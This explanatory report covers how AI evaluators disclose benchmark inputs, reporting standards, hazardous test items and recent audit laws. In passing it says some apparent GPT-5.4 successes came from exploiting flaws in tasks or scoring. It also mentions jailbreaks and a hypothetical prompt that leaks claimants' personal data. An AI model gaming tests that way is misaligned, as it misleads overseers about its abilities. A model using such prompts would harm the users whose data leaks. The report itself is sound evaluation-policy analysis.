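Readers can misunderstand a score if they don't know how small changes to the test affect it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer to each question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but hadn't explained that an easier format might hide an improvement. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not account for all of the difference in results.

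Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on its chemistry and biology tests. The same paper added human experts' scores, and Gemini was ahead on three tests and possibly level on the other three. The comparison is rough, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Readers still learn more about the danger from it than from an improvement on last year's model.

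A bad result can delay a developer's release or drive away customers, and the evaluator may have made a mistake. The developer can't challenge a bad result without knowing which version the evaluator tested, how it ran the model, and what the model did wrong.

Other evaluators need enough detail to repeat the work. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They accept that even a very detailed report may not allow an exact repeat if the model, the harness or the test is private. In that case, another evaluator can write new items to the same specification and check whether the scores are similar, as Scale AI's researchers did with school arithmetic. To do this, the evaluator needs the specification more than the original items.

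Regulators need to know what a result means for their decision. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state which scores would count as evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether those thresholds were set before the test. Regulators can act on such thresholds without reading the test questions. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, while a higher score is only weak evidence that it has the skill and calls for more tests.

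Evaluators should disclose more when more depends on the result. ISED's post says disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. A student who tests a chatbot's spelling needs to disclose less than an institute whose findings could stop a release.

### Publish nearly everything

Some researchers want evaluators to release every item, answer and score. They argue that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias, prevents outsiders from checking the work, and favours whoever has special access. They say evaluators should deal with contamination by continually adding new items. Truong and colleagues disagree with this position but summarise the argument fairly.

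FrontierMath supports this argument, because publishing it in full would have given every developer the same access as OpenAI and let any mathematician look for errors. Full publication also suits researchers who have no reputation yet, since readers can check their work instead of trusting them.

Stanford's HELM shows that evaluators can make their prompts and the models' answers public even in a large evaluation. It covers 42 scenarios with seven kinds of measurement, including fairness and accuracy under changed wording. However, HELM's medical version withholds some items to protect patients.

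The main objection to full publication is that developers can train on whatever evaluators publish, which inflates later scores. Adding items fast enough to prevent this takes more work than many evaluators can manage. Full publication therefore works best for a test that the evaluator won't use again. The researchers who rechecked face-analysis software used new photographs, so publishing the earlier ones would have done the second audit little harm.

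### Publish the design and hide the content

Truong and colleagues want evaluators to publish what a test is meant to measure and the evidence for its validity, but to hide the test items. The best argument for this is that readers' questions are mostly about the test's design. Suppose a company sells a "general intelligence" test that consists mostly of programming problems. A reader can spot the mismatch from a one-page specification and would learn little more from the problems, while a developer gains most from the problems.

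NIST's face recognition tests show that people can trust a test whose items they never see. NIST often keeps its photographs secret even after a test ends, but it publishes its procedures, standard error measures and analyses of demographic bias. Governments and companies use the results widely. NIST is a public body with no products to sell, so a private evaluator might need to disclose more to earn the same trust.

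The proposal has a problem with scoring. Truong and colleagues count the marking rule and the formula for combining marks as content, and they want evaluators to hide those too. They cite economists who studied what happens when people don't know how much each part of their work will count. A developer that doesn't know whether an evaluator will give more weight to programming or translation has a reason to work on both. The economists found that hiding the weights can work better than any fully open scheme, provided the person being assessed dislikes risk and knows better than the assessor which parts of the work come easily.

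But readers can't interpret a combined score without the weights. If a model gets 90% on programming and 50% on translation, its overall score could be anything between the two. ISED takes the opposite view from Truong and colleagues here and wants evaluators to share the equation or code for the measure, the instructions for human markers, and the prompt and version of any model that marks the answers.

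Evaluators can satisfy both sides by keeping the test's weights secret until the developer has submitted its model, publishing them with the score, and choosing new ones for the next test.

### Disclose by audience

ISED's post starts from maximum transparency and allows exceptions depending on who will receive the information. The strongest argument for this approach is that information useful to one recipient can be dangerous or damaging if another has it. A developer needs to see a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) to fix it, but publishing the jailbreak would show everyone how to misuse the model. A regulator can examine hazardous questions in a secure room closed to the public.

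ISED's default is disclosure, but it says evaluators can substantially reduce contamination only by withholding a large proportion of their test sets, because developers can use released items to generate similar training data. In practice, ISED would withhold mostly the same items from the public as Truong and colleagues. Its default matters mainly because it requires evaluators to justify each thing they withhold.

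Telling some audiences more than others creates insiders, which full publication avoids. Somebody has to decide whom to trust, and established institutes will qualify more easily than an academic or a journalist. An evaluator can at least publish a list of who has seen which parts of the test. Such a list would have revealed OpenAI's access to FrontierMath without revealing any of the problems.

Even so, disclosure by audience is the most practical of the three approaches because it can include the best parts of the other two. The public gets the test design with every result and the test items when the evaluator retires them, unless those items are hazardous.

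### What the main guides ask for

Evaluators now have at least six guides to reporting. STREAM sets 28 criteria, each worth one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for developers' own reports, but they advise companies to let any outside evaluators they hire fill in the parts those evaluators know best, such as how they built the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a template for describing the circumstances of an evaluation, including who did it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) wrote its guidance for outsiders who run existing automated tests. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 lists what reports on the most capable models should cover.

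| Subject | ISED | NAAIMES | Staufer and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Questions to answer and intended use | Objective and construct | Goal and scope | Capability and threat | Claim under test |
| Choice of inputs | Kinds of task, languages, date, and whether the set is public | Reasons for choosing each benchmark and for any split of the items | Limits of the sampling; other guides for the rest | Number of items run, number in the full test, and selection method for any subset | Enough about the tasks, or the mix of tasks, to show what they test |
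| Example items | Possibly invented ones, where real ones are dangerous | Not listed | Other guides | At least one, and whether it is typical | Not listed |
| Test conditions | Version and settings | Version, provider, settings and full logs | Access, computing power, time and funding | Exact version, active safeguards and prompting methods | Version, tools, harness, safeguards and budget |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals | Confidence intervals or similar | Limitations and assumptions | Uncertainty and number of runs | Checks for cheating, contamination and refusals |
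| Conflicts of interest | Relationship with the developer | Not listed | Selection and payment of auditors | Not listed | Not listed |

The sixth guide is NIST's draft AI 800-2. NIST says consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. The draft covers choosing benchmarks in the first of its three stages and analyzing and reporting results in the last, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NAAIMES refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on most steps in its own guidance.

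#### The choice of inputs

McCaslin and colleagues give the most exact rule on input selection. An evaluator that runs only some of a test's items has to state the size of the full test and explain how it picked the subset, for example at random. They note that choosing unusually hard items can set the standard too high, which could make a dangerous model look safe. But a subset that concentrates on one dangerous skill may be more relevant to the threat than the full test.

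This rule covers only the last step, from the full test to the items the evaluator ran. If the test's makers had kept only the questions that one model failed, even a random sample of them would give a misleading failure rate. An evaluator should therefore also disclose how the original candidate items were filtered and how much weight it gave each group of items.

ISED has the fullest list of questions about the test items. Evaluators should say when they created the dataset, what style of writing it uses, and whether any answers depend on time or place. For example, the answer to "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" changes after some elections, so a two-year-old answer key could mark a model's correct answer wrong.

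NAAIMES mostly tells evaluators what to record, and leaves open how much of it they should publish. It asks them to keep the settings they tried and discarded as well as the final ones. A regulator or another evaluator can ask for this record later, even if the evaluator never publishes it. Without it, nobody can find out whether the evaluator tried 20 versions of a prompt and reported the best.

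OpenAI's playbook asks for less detail about the test items, and only where security and confidentiality allow. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises the playbook's requirements as covering the system, its tools and harness, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources, and the checks on the results, but leaves out the tasks. A standard based on this summary could let an evaluator describe its setup in detail without saying what it asked the model to do.

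#### Conditions and interests

OpenAI's list is stronger on test conditions. The playbook cites a UK AISI test in which raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator that described every task but left out the budget would have given readers a poor idea of what the model could do.

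The playbook also recommends that evaluators explain which apparent successes they disqualified and why. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after its reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring.

OpenAI's list leaves out payment and editorial control, which is a serious gap because the company approves what its outside testers publish. ISED and Staufer et al. both want evaluators to disclose such relationships, and Brundage et al. would require auditors to disclose financial ties.

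The guides may converge. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write open specifications for assessing AI systems against international standards. But UK AISI reports that members of the international network still haven't agreed on how flexible report templates should be, given how much evaluations vary. ISED warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming, presumably because an evaluator or developer could fill in every box without explaining much.

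### How far published reports comply

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on the nine elements of their template, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluation covered (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes how the auditors were selected and who paid them. Only three reports gave any information about integrity, mostly about the people who had provided human scores for comparison.

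Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and the British and American government institutes). These evaluators explained slightly more overall than developers did, with an average score of about 0.97 compared with 0.80, but all seven of their reports scored zero on integrity. A zero on integrity matters more for outside evaluators than for developers, because readers value an outside evaluation mainly for its independence.

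The scores are crude because they measure how openly an evaluator reported. An evaluator that did no independent review could get full marks for saying so and explaining why. The scores are also out of date. In 2026, METR disclosed that OpenAI had required approval of METR's post, which is the kind of information these earlier reports lacked.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined a narrower set of reports in more detail. It compared STREAM with one spring 2025 report each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, so there were 23 to meet. For 16 of these, at least one company fully or partly met the criterion on at least one test, and for eight, at least one company fully met it.

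No company did nearly as well on any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Each company could improve by copying what its rivals already did. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

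None of the three met the other seven criteria. No company gave an example question or a full account of how it had drawn out the model's best performance, and none stated clearly what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Some of the gaps would be easy to fill by copying a few details from a benchmark's original paper, such as the number of questions, as the researchers suggest.

STREAM counts only what appears in the report, so a company that linked to the original paper would get no credit for details there, and some of the missing information may already have been public. The researchers graded the companies against a standard that all three of them had helped to write. But they chose companies that published unusually detailed reports, so the rest of the industry would probably score lower.

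People who work on evaluations told Staufer and colleagues that they left out details about evaluators because they were short of time or thought the technical details were enough. Few rules called for those details. Of the 21 governance documents that the researchers examined, including companies' own policies, only eight called for information about integrity and only two for information about access and resources.

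More disclosure won't always help decision-makers. The same interviews suggested that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level, because they lack the time and the technical background, and that other evaluators use the reports more. Two pages on what the result means for its decision may be more useful to a regulator than the complete logs, though it should be able to ask for them.

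### The developer's chance to respond

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. An evaluator can do this by setting a deadline, asking for written comments and deciding for itself what to change. It can then publish the company's response with the report.

The ChemBio researchers sent each company's safety team a summary of their judgements and reasons, invited objections, and considered these before settling the scores. McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean. Readers can then see both arguments where a developer and an evaluator still disagree.

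Evaluators should also list the changes they made after the developer's review. Readers would learn more from a line such as "we corrected the model's version number and removed one sentence about its training" than from a bare notice like METR's.

#### Errors that only one side looks for

Developers look for grading mistakes among the answers that the evaluator marked wrong. They have little reason to report a wrong answer that the evaluator marked right, so their corrections can make a score less accurate.

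Suppose an evaluator marks 140 of 200 answers correct, or 70%. It wrongly failed six good answers and passed four bad ones, so the true score is 142, or 71%. The developer finds the six mistakes that lowered its score, and the evaluator corrects only those, which raises the score to 146, or 73%, further from the true score than the original was.

The evaluator can avoid this by checking a random sample of the passes as carefully as the developer has checked the failures. If 4 of 70 sampled passes were undeserved, the evaluator should expect about 8 among all 140 and check the other 70 as well.

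#### How much of the test to reveal

To contest a failure, the developer usually has to see the question and the reason for the mark. Running the test on the developer's own servers doesn't necessarily give it this information. The developer no longer has the questions if it kept its promise to store no logs, and even with logs it may not know which answers the evaluator marked wrong.

The evaluator could show the developer a random sample of the failures and then retire those items. If the model failed 60 questions, the developer might see ten and prove that the evaluator marked three of them unfairly. The evaluator should then recheck all 60, because correcting only those three would leave perhaps 15 other unfair marks in the score. A developer that wants to challenge the other 50 could ask an independent reviewer to read them.

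### Hazardous items in biology and cybersecurity

Some test items would be dangerous to publish even if no developer trained on them. A question about how to make a weapon, published with its correct answer, could help someone make one. ISED wants evaluators to share such datasets only with carefully vetted people who have a legitimate need.

Evaluators may keep test items secret to prevent contamination or to prevent misuse, and the two reasons often require withholding items from different people. Preventing contamination mainly means keeping items from developers, while preventing misuse means keeping them from the public, even though the developer may need to see them to repair its safeguards. An evaluator that only marks an item "confidential" doesn't tell anyone which reason applies.

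The reasons for keeping test inputs secret last for different lengths of time. An evaluator can publish ordinary questions once it has retired them. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous will still be dangerous in ten years, so retiring the question doesn't make it safe to publish. Cybersecurity tasks fall between these cases. A task based on a flaw in real software becomes less dangerous once the maker has fixed it and most users have installed the update, but a general technique for finding such flaws may remain useful to attackers.

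#### What readers can still learn

Readers can learn a lot about a hazardous test without seeing the dangerous parts. ISED suggests that evaluators share how they created and validated the dataset, along with descriptive information and perhaps some invented examples. McCaslin and colleagues prefer one real item with the dangerous details blanked out. In their example, a question about altering a pathogen, they withhold the pathogen and the procedure but disclose that the question has four parts, assumes a well-equipped laboratory, and is slightly harder than average for the test.

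In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described the subject of its 33 private questions about biological weapons only in general terms and gave no example. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* says that readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for planning and reasoning. A high score would be much more worrying if they asked for planning and reasoning, because an attacker can already look up many simple facts. One redacted question would have helped, as would a sentence stating how many of the 33 questions were of each type.

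Some summaries are also risky. If an evaluator published a model's scores for each step of an attack, readers could see where the model would help an attacker most. The evaluator could give those scores to the developer and the government, and publish only its overall conclusion.

#### Checking claims of danger

A developer or an evaluator could use safety as an excuse to hide a weak test. STREAM tries to prevent this by requiring a statement from an independent third party, such as a government institute. The developer may leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it confirms that it showed the third party that detail, and the third party says so in the report.

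To be useful, the third party's statement should include how many questions the reviewers read, whether they agreed with the answers, and whether the questions matched the threat in the report. Readers learn only that the questions exist if the statement is just "We have seen the questions." The reviewers also need relevant expertise, since a cybersecurity specialist can't judge a virology question.

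Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping dangerous items separate from harmless ones. If 30 of a test's 200 questions are hazardous, the evaluator can put those in a separate file with their own score and treat the remaining 170 as ordinary items. If all 200 stay together, the hazardous 30 are a reason to keep the whole test secret permanently.

### A sample record for a 200-item test

Suppose a government department commissions an evaluator to test its benefits chatbot before launch. The pool has 960 questions, two for each combination of benefit, claimant, language and way of asking. The 240 questions about two benefits for people too ill to work are urgent, and the other 720 are routine. The evaluator draws 100 from each group. Everyone receives the following record with the result.

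| Entry | What the evaluator publishes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot gives wrong advice about eligibility no more often than telephone staff do |
| Coverage | Eight benefits, five kinds of claimant, three languages and four ways of asking; no questions about appeals |
| Source of the pool | Benefits advisers adapted 700 questions from call records and wrote 260; they removed unclear questions but did not select by difficulty |
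| Selection | 100 urgent and 100 routine questions, chosen by a public lottery draw after the developer froze the chatbot; no replacements |
| System | Version 2.3 with its normal safeguards and access to official guidance; one attempt at each question |
| Scoring | Two advisers marked each answer without knowing whether it came from the chatbot or a person; a third settled 11 disagreements |
| Result | 15 urgent and 4 routine answers wrong; 5.1% wrong after weighting by expected use (95% interval about 3% to 10%) |
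| Comparison | Telephone staff got 14 urgent and 6 routine answers wrong on the same questions; 6.8% after weighting (about 4% to 13%) |
| Examples | Three questions, chosen at random from the 200 and then retired |
| Limits | Some questions resemble each other, so the true intervals may be wider; the call records are a year old |
| Interests | The department paid a fixed fee; the developer had ten working days to comment but no veto; the evaluator corrected one date |
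| Exposure | Five advisers and 12 telephone staff saw the questions; the developer's servers received them under an agreement to keep no logs |

In the call records, 10% of questions are urgent, so the weighted error rate is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 4%, or 5.1%. The chatbot did slightly better than the staff overall, but the intervals overlap so much that the test hasn't shown which is more accurate, and the department can't yet say that the claim is true.

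The evaluator also has material that it shares with only some people. While preparing the test, one of its staff found a prompt that makes the chatbot reveal another claimant's personal details. The prompt came from a deliberate search, so the evaluator reports it separately and doesn't count it in the error rate.

| Material | Public | Developer | Department and regulator | Other evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
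| The 200 questions and answer key | Three examples now, the rest after retirement | The three examples and five failed questions | All, at the evaluator's office | A random 30, under a confidentiality agreement |
| The 760 unused questions | Nothing until retirement | Nothing until retirement | Inspection on request | The instructions for writing similar ones |
| The chatbot's 19 wrong answers | Number of each type of mistake | Five in full, and a description of each of the others | All in full | Any that fall within their 30 questions |
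| The prompt that reveals personal details | A general description, once the developer has fixed the fault | Full details the same day | Full details the same day | Full details after the fix, if they need to retest it |
| The original call records | Nothing | Nothing | Inspection by the regulator, where the law allows | Nothing |

The developer would probably like to see all 19 failed questions, but if the evaluator handed them over and retired them, the next test would be easier. A chatbot that gets 15% of urgent questions wrong should fail about 36 of the 240 urgent questions in the pool. Removing the 15 known failures among them would leave about 21 in 225, so the same chatbot's error rate on urgent questions would drop to about 9% without any improvement.

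Retiring all 200 questions together would avoid this bias, because the evaluator chose them at random. But it would leave only 140 urgent questions, enough for one more test of the same size. The evaluator instead chooses five of the failures at random, gives them to the developer, and has the advisers write new questions of similar difficulty for the same combinations.

For the other 14 failures, the developer gets a description such as "told a claimant with a part-time job that she could not apply". The developer can use this to look for the fault in how the chatbot handles part-time work, but can't train the chatbot on the exact question. If the developer thinks one of the 14 marks is unfair, it can ask the regulator to read the question and the full answer.

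## What laws and contracts require

Almost every entry in that sample record would be voluntary today. Legislators have started to require audits of AI systems, but their rules mostly cover who may act as an auditor and what a company has to publish afterwards, and rarely mention test inputs. The developer and the evaluator settle the rest in their contract.

| Rule | Who picks the test inputs | Who may see them | What has to be published | Consequence of a breach |
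|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (in force) | Mostly nobody, because auditors use records of real applicants | Not covered | Summary of results and source of the data | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer and its outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office receives a random sample | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce a risk | None for breaking the Code; fines for breaking the AI Act |
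| California, SB 813 (voluntary) | The auditor, which tells the state what it plans to use | Not covered | Nothing about individual tests | Loss of official status |
| California, AB 1405 (from 2029) | Not covered | Not covered, but auditors keep records for 10 years | The auditor's details, not its reports | Removal from the register |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Not covered | Auditors see what they reasonably need | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

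### New York City's rule on audit data

Local Law 144 is the only one of the five that specifies which data auditors must use. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and largely replaces an employer's judgement. Since July 2023, an employer in New York City can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each rate by the rate for the most selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

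Auditors have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, they may use test data instead. The employer's published summary must then explain why historical data was not used and describe how the auditor generated or obtained the test data. The city requires this disclosure for invented inputs, while most guides to testing chatbots only recommend it.

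An auditor who uses real records can't write easy cases, but the choice of records can still benefit an employer. An employer may rely on an audit that combines several employers' records, as long as it contributed its own. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 applicants, half of them women. At nine of them, the tool selects 30% of both men and women. At the tenth, it selects 30% of men and 12% of women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4. In the combined data, the tool selects 30% of men and 28.2% of women, so the tenth employer can publish a ratio of 0.94.

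Few employers seem to publish the documents that the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers for them. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or has concluded that it doesn't apply.

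The city has done little to check whether companies comply, which limits what its rules on audit data can achieve. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relies largely on complaints, but applicants who don't know that a tool screened them have no reason to complain.

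### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them but, as NPR points out, doesn't require outside evaluators. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign agree to have qualified outsiders test a model that could pose a systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

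The Code grants these evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying how much that is. Charnock and colleagues explain that access may count as appropriate if it reflects "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and they suggest a level of access for each. At the first level, evaluators can query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the second, they can also see some of its internal activity and receive substantial information. At the third, they can inspect and retrain the whole model. Charnock and colleagues consider the first level suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, but a developer that offered only that level for a major release could still argue that it had followed best practice.

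The Code doesn't prescribe test inputs, but signatories that report an evaluation to the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen inputs with the model's outputs, and supply more on request. If 30% of a test's items were faulty, a random sample of five would include at least one faulty item 83% of the time. An outside evaluator that wants to keep its items hidden from the developer would need to send the sample directly to the office.

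Signatories also promise not to train on the inputs that external evaluators use to test a model after its release, or on the model's answers, without the evaluators' permission. This protects evaluators less than the zero data retention that ARC Prize demands, but it applies to those who have no power to negotiate their own terms.

The Code is voluntary, so the European Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act itself. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software. Once those rules take effect, the data used to test such a system will have to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but the system's maker will choose it.

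### Illinois and its annual audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of companies that build the most capable models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year.

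The Act doesn't mention test inputs, and an auditor could comply with it without running the model. The developer has to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside testers. The auditor checks whether the developer did so. If the developer promises in its framework to run a biology test of 300 questions but runs only 100, the auditor should report the deviation. If the developer had promised only 100 easy questions, running them would have been enough to comply, and the Act would not oblige the auditor to object that they were too easy. This is why NPR could report in autumn 2026 that no law required outside evaluations, even though Illinois had already required outside audits.

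The Act is more specific about the auditor's access and independence. Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can make them read this material on its premises and stop them from taking notes or copies. Their report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information they reviewed, name everyone who took part, and disclose any conflicts of interest. The outside evaluators' reports that Staufer and colleagues scored left out most information of this kind.

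The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so they may know no more than the public does. If they obtain the full report or the auditor's working papers, those documents are exempt from freedom of information requests. An auditor could therefore show the state its hidden test items without the risk that a developer would get them through such a request.

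Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### California's two laws on auditors

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, comes closer than any other American law on advanced AI to requiring evaluators to explain how they choose their tests. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set up an application process for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Each applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use.

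State officials can therefore question a weak test before they approve the organisation that plans to use it. But the law sets no standard for the tests, and it doesn't mention sampling, hidden items or contamination. Once approved, an organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its methods, from which it can redact trade secrets. It doesn't have to publish its results. The agency can suspend or end the approval, for example if the organisation misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest.

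The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these organisations. Some may want to because, if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers a reason to prefer an approved organisation with undemanding tests, unless the agency looks closely at the benchmarks.

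The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors can sell or carry out these audits. An evaluator that measures only what a model can do may not need to register.

Registered auditors must give the state a description of their procedures to publish. The final version of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires them to name the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or valid. An earlier draft required enough detail for a third party to judge whether the audits met recognised industry standards. Legislators removed that requirement, which would have been more useful for finding out how an auditor selects its test inputs.

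The audit report goes to the company, which doesn't have to publish it. The auditor has to state the limits of its work, including anything within the agreed scope that it didn't assess. If a contract to audit the benefits chatbot covered three languages and the auditor tested only English, it would have to disclose that in the report, but it wouldn't have to mention the other two languages if the contract covered only English. Auditors also have to keep the evidence behind their results for at least 10 years, so an investigator should be able to check the test set years later. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, but it first gets a chance to correct the problem.

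### The FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a check that Illinois lacks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, two outside bodies would assess a developer. A licensed verification organisation would judge whether the developer's safety framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, and an auditor would certify that the developer followed it. A developer that promised to run 100 easy biology questions and did so could satisfy the auditor, but the verification organisation could still reject the framework.

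The bill omits detailed technical standards, so the verification organisations would have a large say in what counts as an adequate test. Developers would have to publish their frameworks. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be a far heavier sanction than a $1 million fine.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as a proposal. If the bill passes, it could replace the Illinois audit for many developers. Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal law instead of the state law if the state has recognised the federal law and the federal audit requirements are at least equivalent.

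### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised less than any of these laws require. According to NPR, they agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could meet the commitment to work with an evaluator by paying a firm to read its policies. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them risks its reputation but no legal penalty.

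Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. Unlike outside evaluators, embedded evaluators may be able to see which internal tests a developer ran and never reported.

They are less suited to running hidden tests, because any items they brought would probably end up on the developer's computers. Their independence is also open to question. Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote its products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

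The new state laws may not settle whether such a firm could serve as a statutory auditor. Illinois will bar an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a "financial interest" in the other, but the Act doesn't define the term. California's AB 1405 is broader and covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access to many outside evaluators with less access but more independence. Developers could use both, with embedded evaluators checking the internal records and outside evaluators running the tests whose items have to stay hidden.

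### What contracts say about test inputs

Private agreements differ on who chooses the inputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that develop the most advanced models, describes some assessments in which outside assessors check the developer's own tests, sometimes by rerunning them with the same prompts. In others, the assessors choose their own methods. A developer could call either kind independent testing, but only the second can reveal a danger that the developer's tests missed.

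OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. One extract makes the evaluator's "work product" confidential. An evaluator could easily overlook that this term might cover test items it wrote during the project. Items it already had are exempt if it can show that it had them first. Publishing a fingerprint of its item pool before signing would give the evaluator good evidence of this.

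The same extract makes the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to disclose them, at least any that OpenAI hadn't already made public.

Another extract covers models, including individual versions of a model, that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the evaluator wants to publish. If an evaluator tested an early checkpoint and OpenAI released only a later one, the early checkpoint's results would stay confidential unless OpenAI agreed to their publication. This could hide the most useful comparison, between a version that failed a test and the corrected version that passed it.

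Some terms are looser. One extract ends most duties of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version of a model.

### Review before publication

OpenAI has reviewed external evaluators' reports for confidentiality and accuracy, including METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and one on GPT-5 by Irregular, a security company. METR said in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI had required approval because it had shared sensitive information for the evaluation, so the review was in effect a condition of deeper access. METR added that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. It included a similar notice in its 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

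Developers have good reasons to check for secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with access to a model's safety filters learns how to bypass them, and that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help someone work out its architecture. An evaluator that works for several developers could also accidentally pass one company's methods to another. The evaluator may not recognise which details are sensitive, so it can't safely make every redaction decision alone.

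Evaluators object that they have little say over the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate conditions. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, also told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

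Accuracy is a much weaker reason for review. A developer that thinks a finding is wrong can send the evaluator its evidence or publish a reply without having a veto. For example, when outsiders reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst-case misuse of gpt-oss, its freely downloadable models, OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

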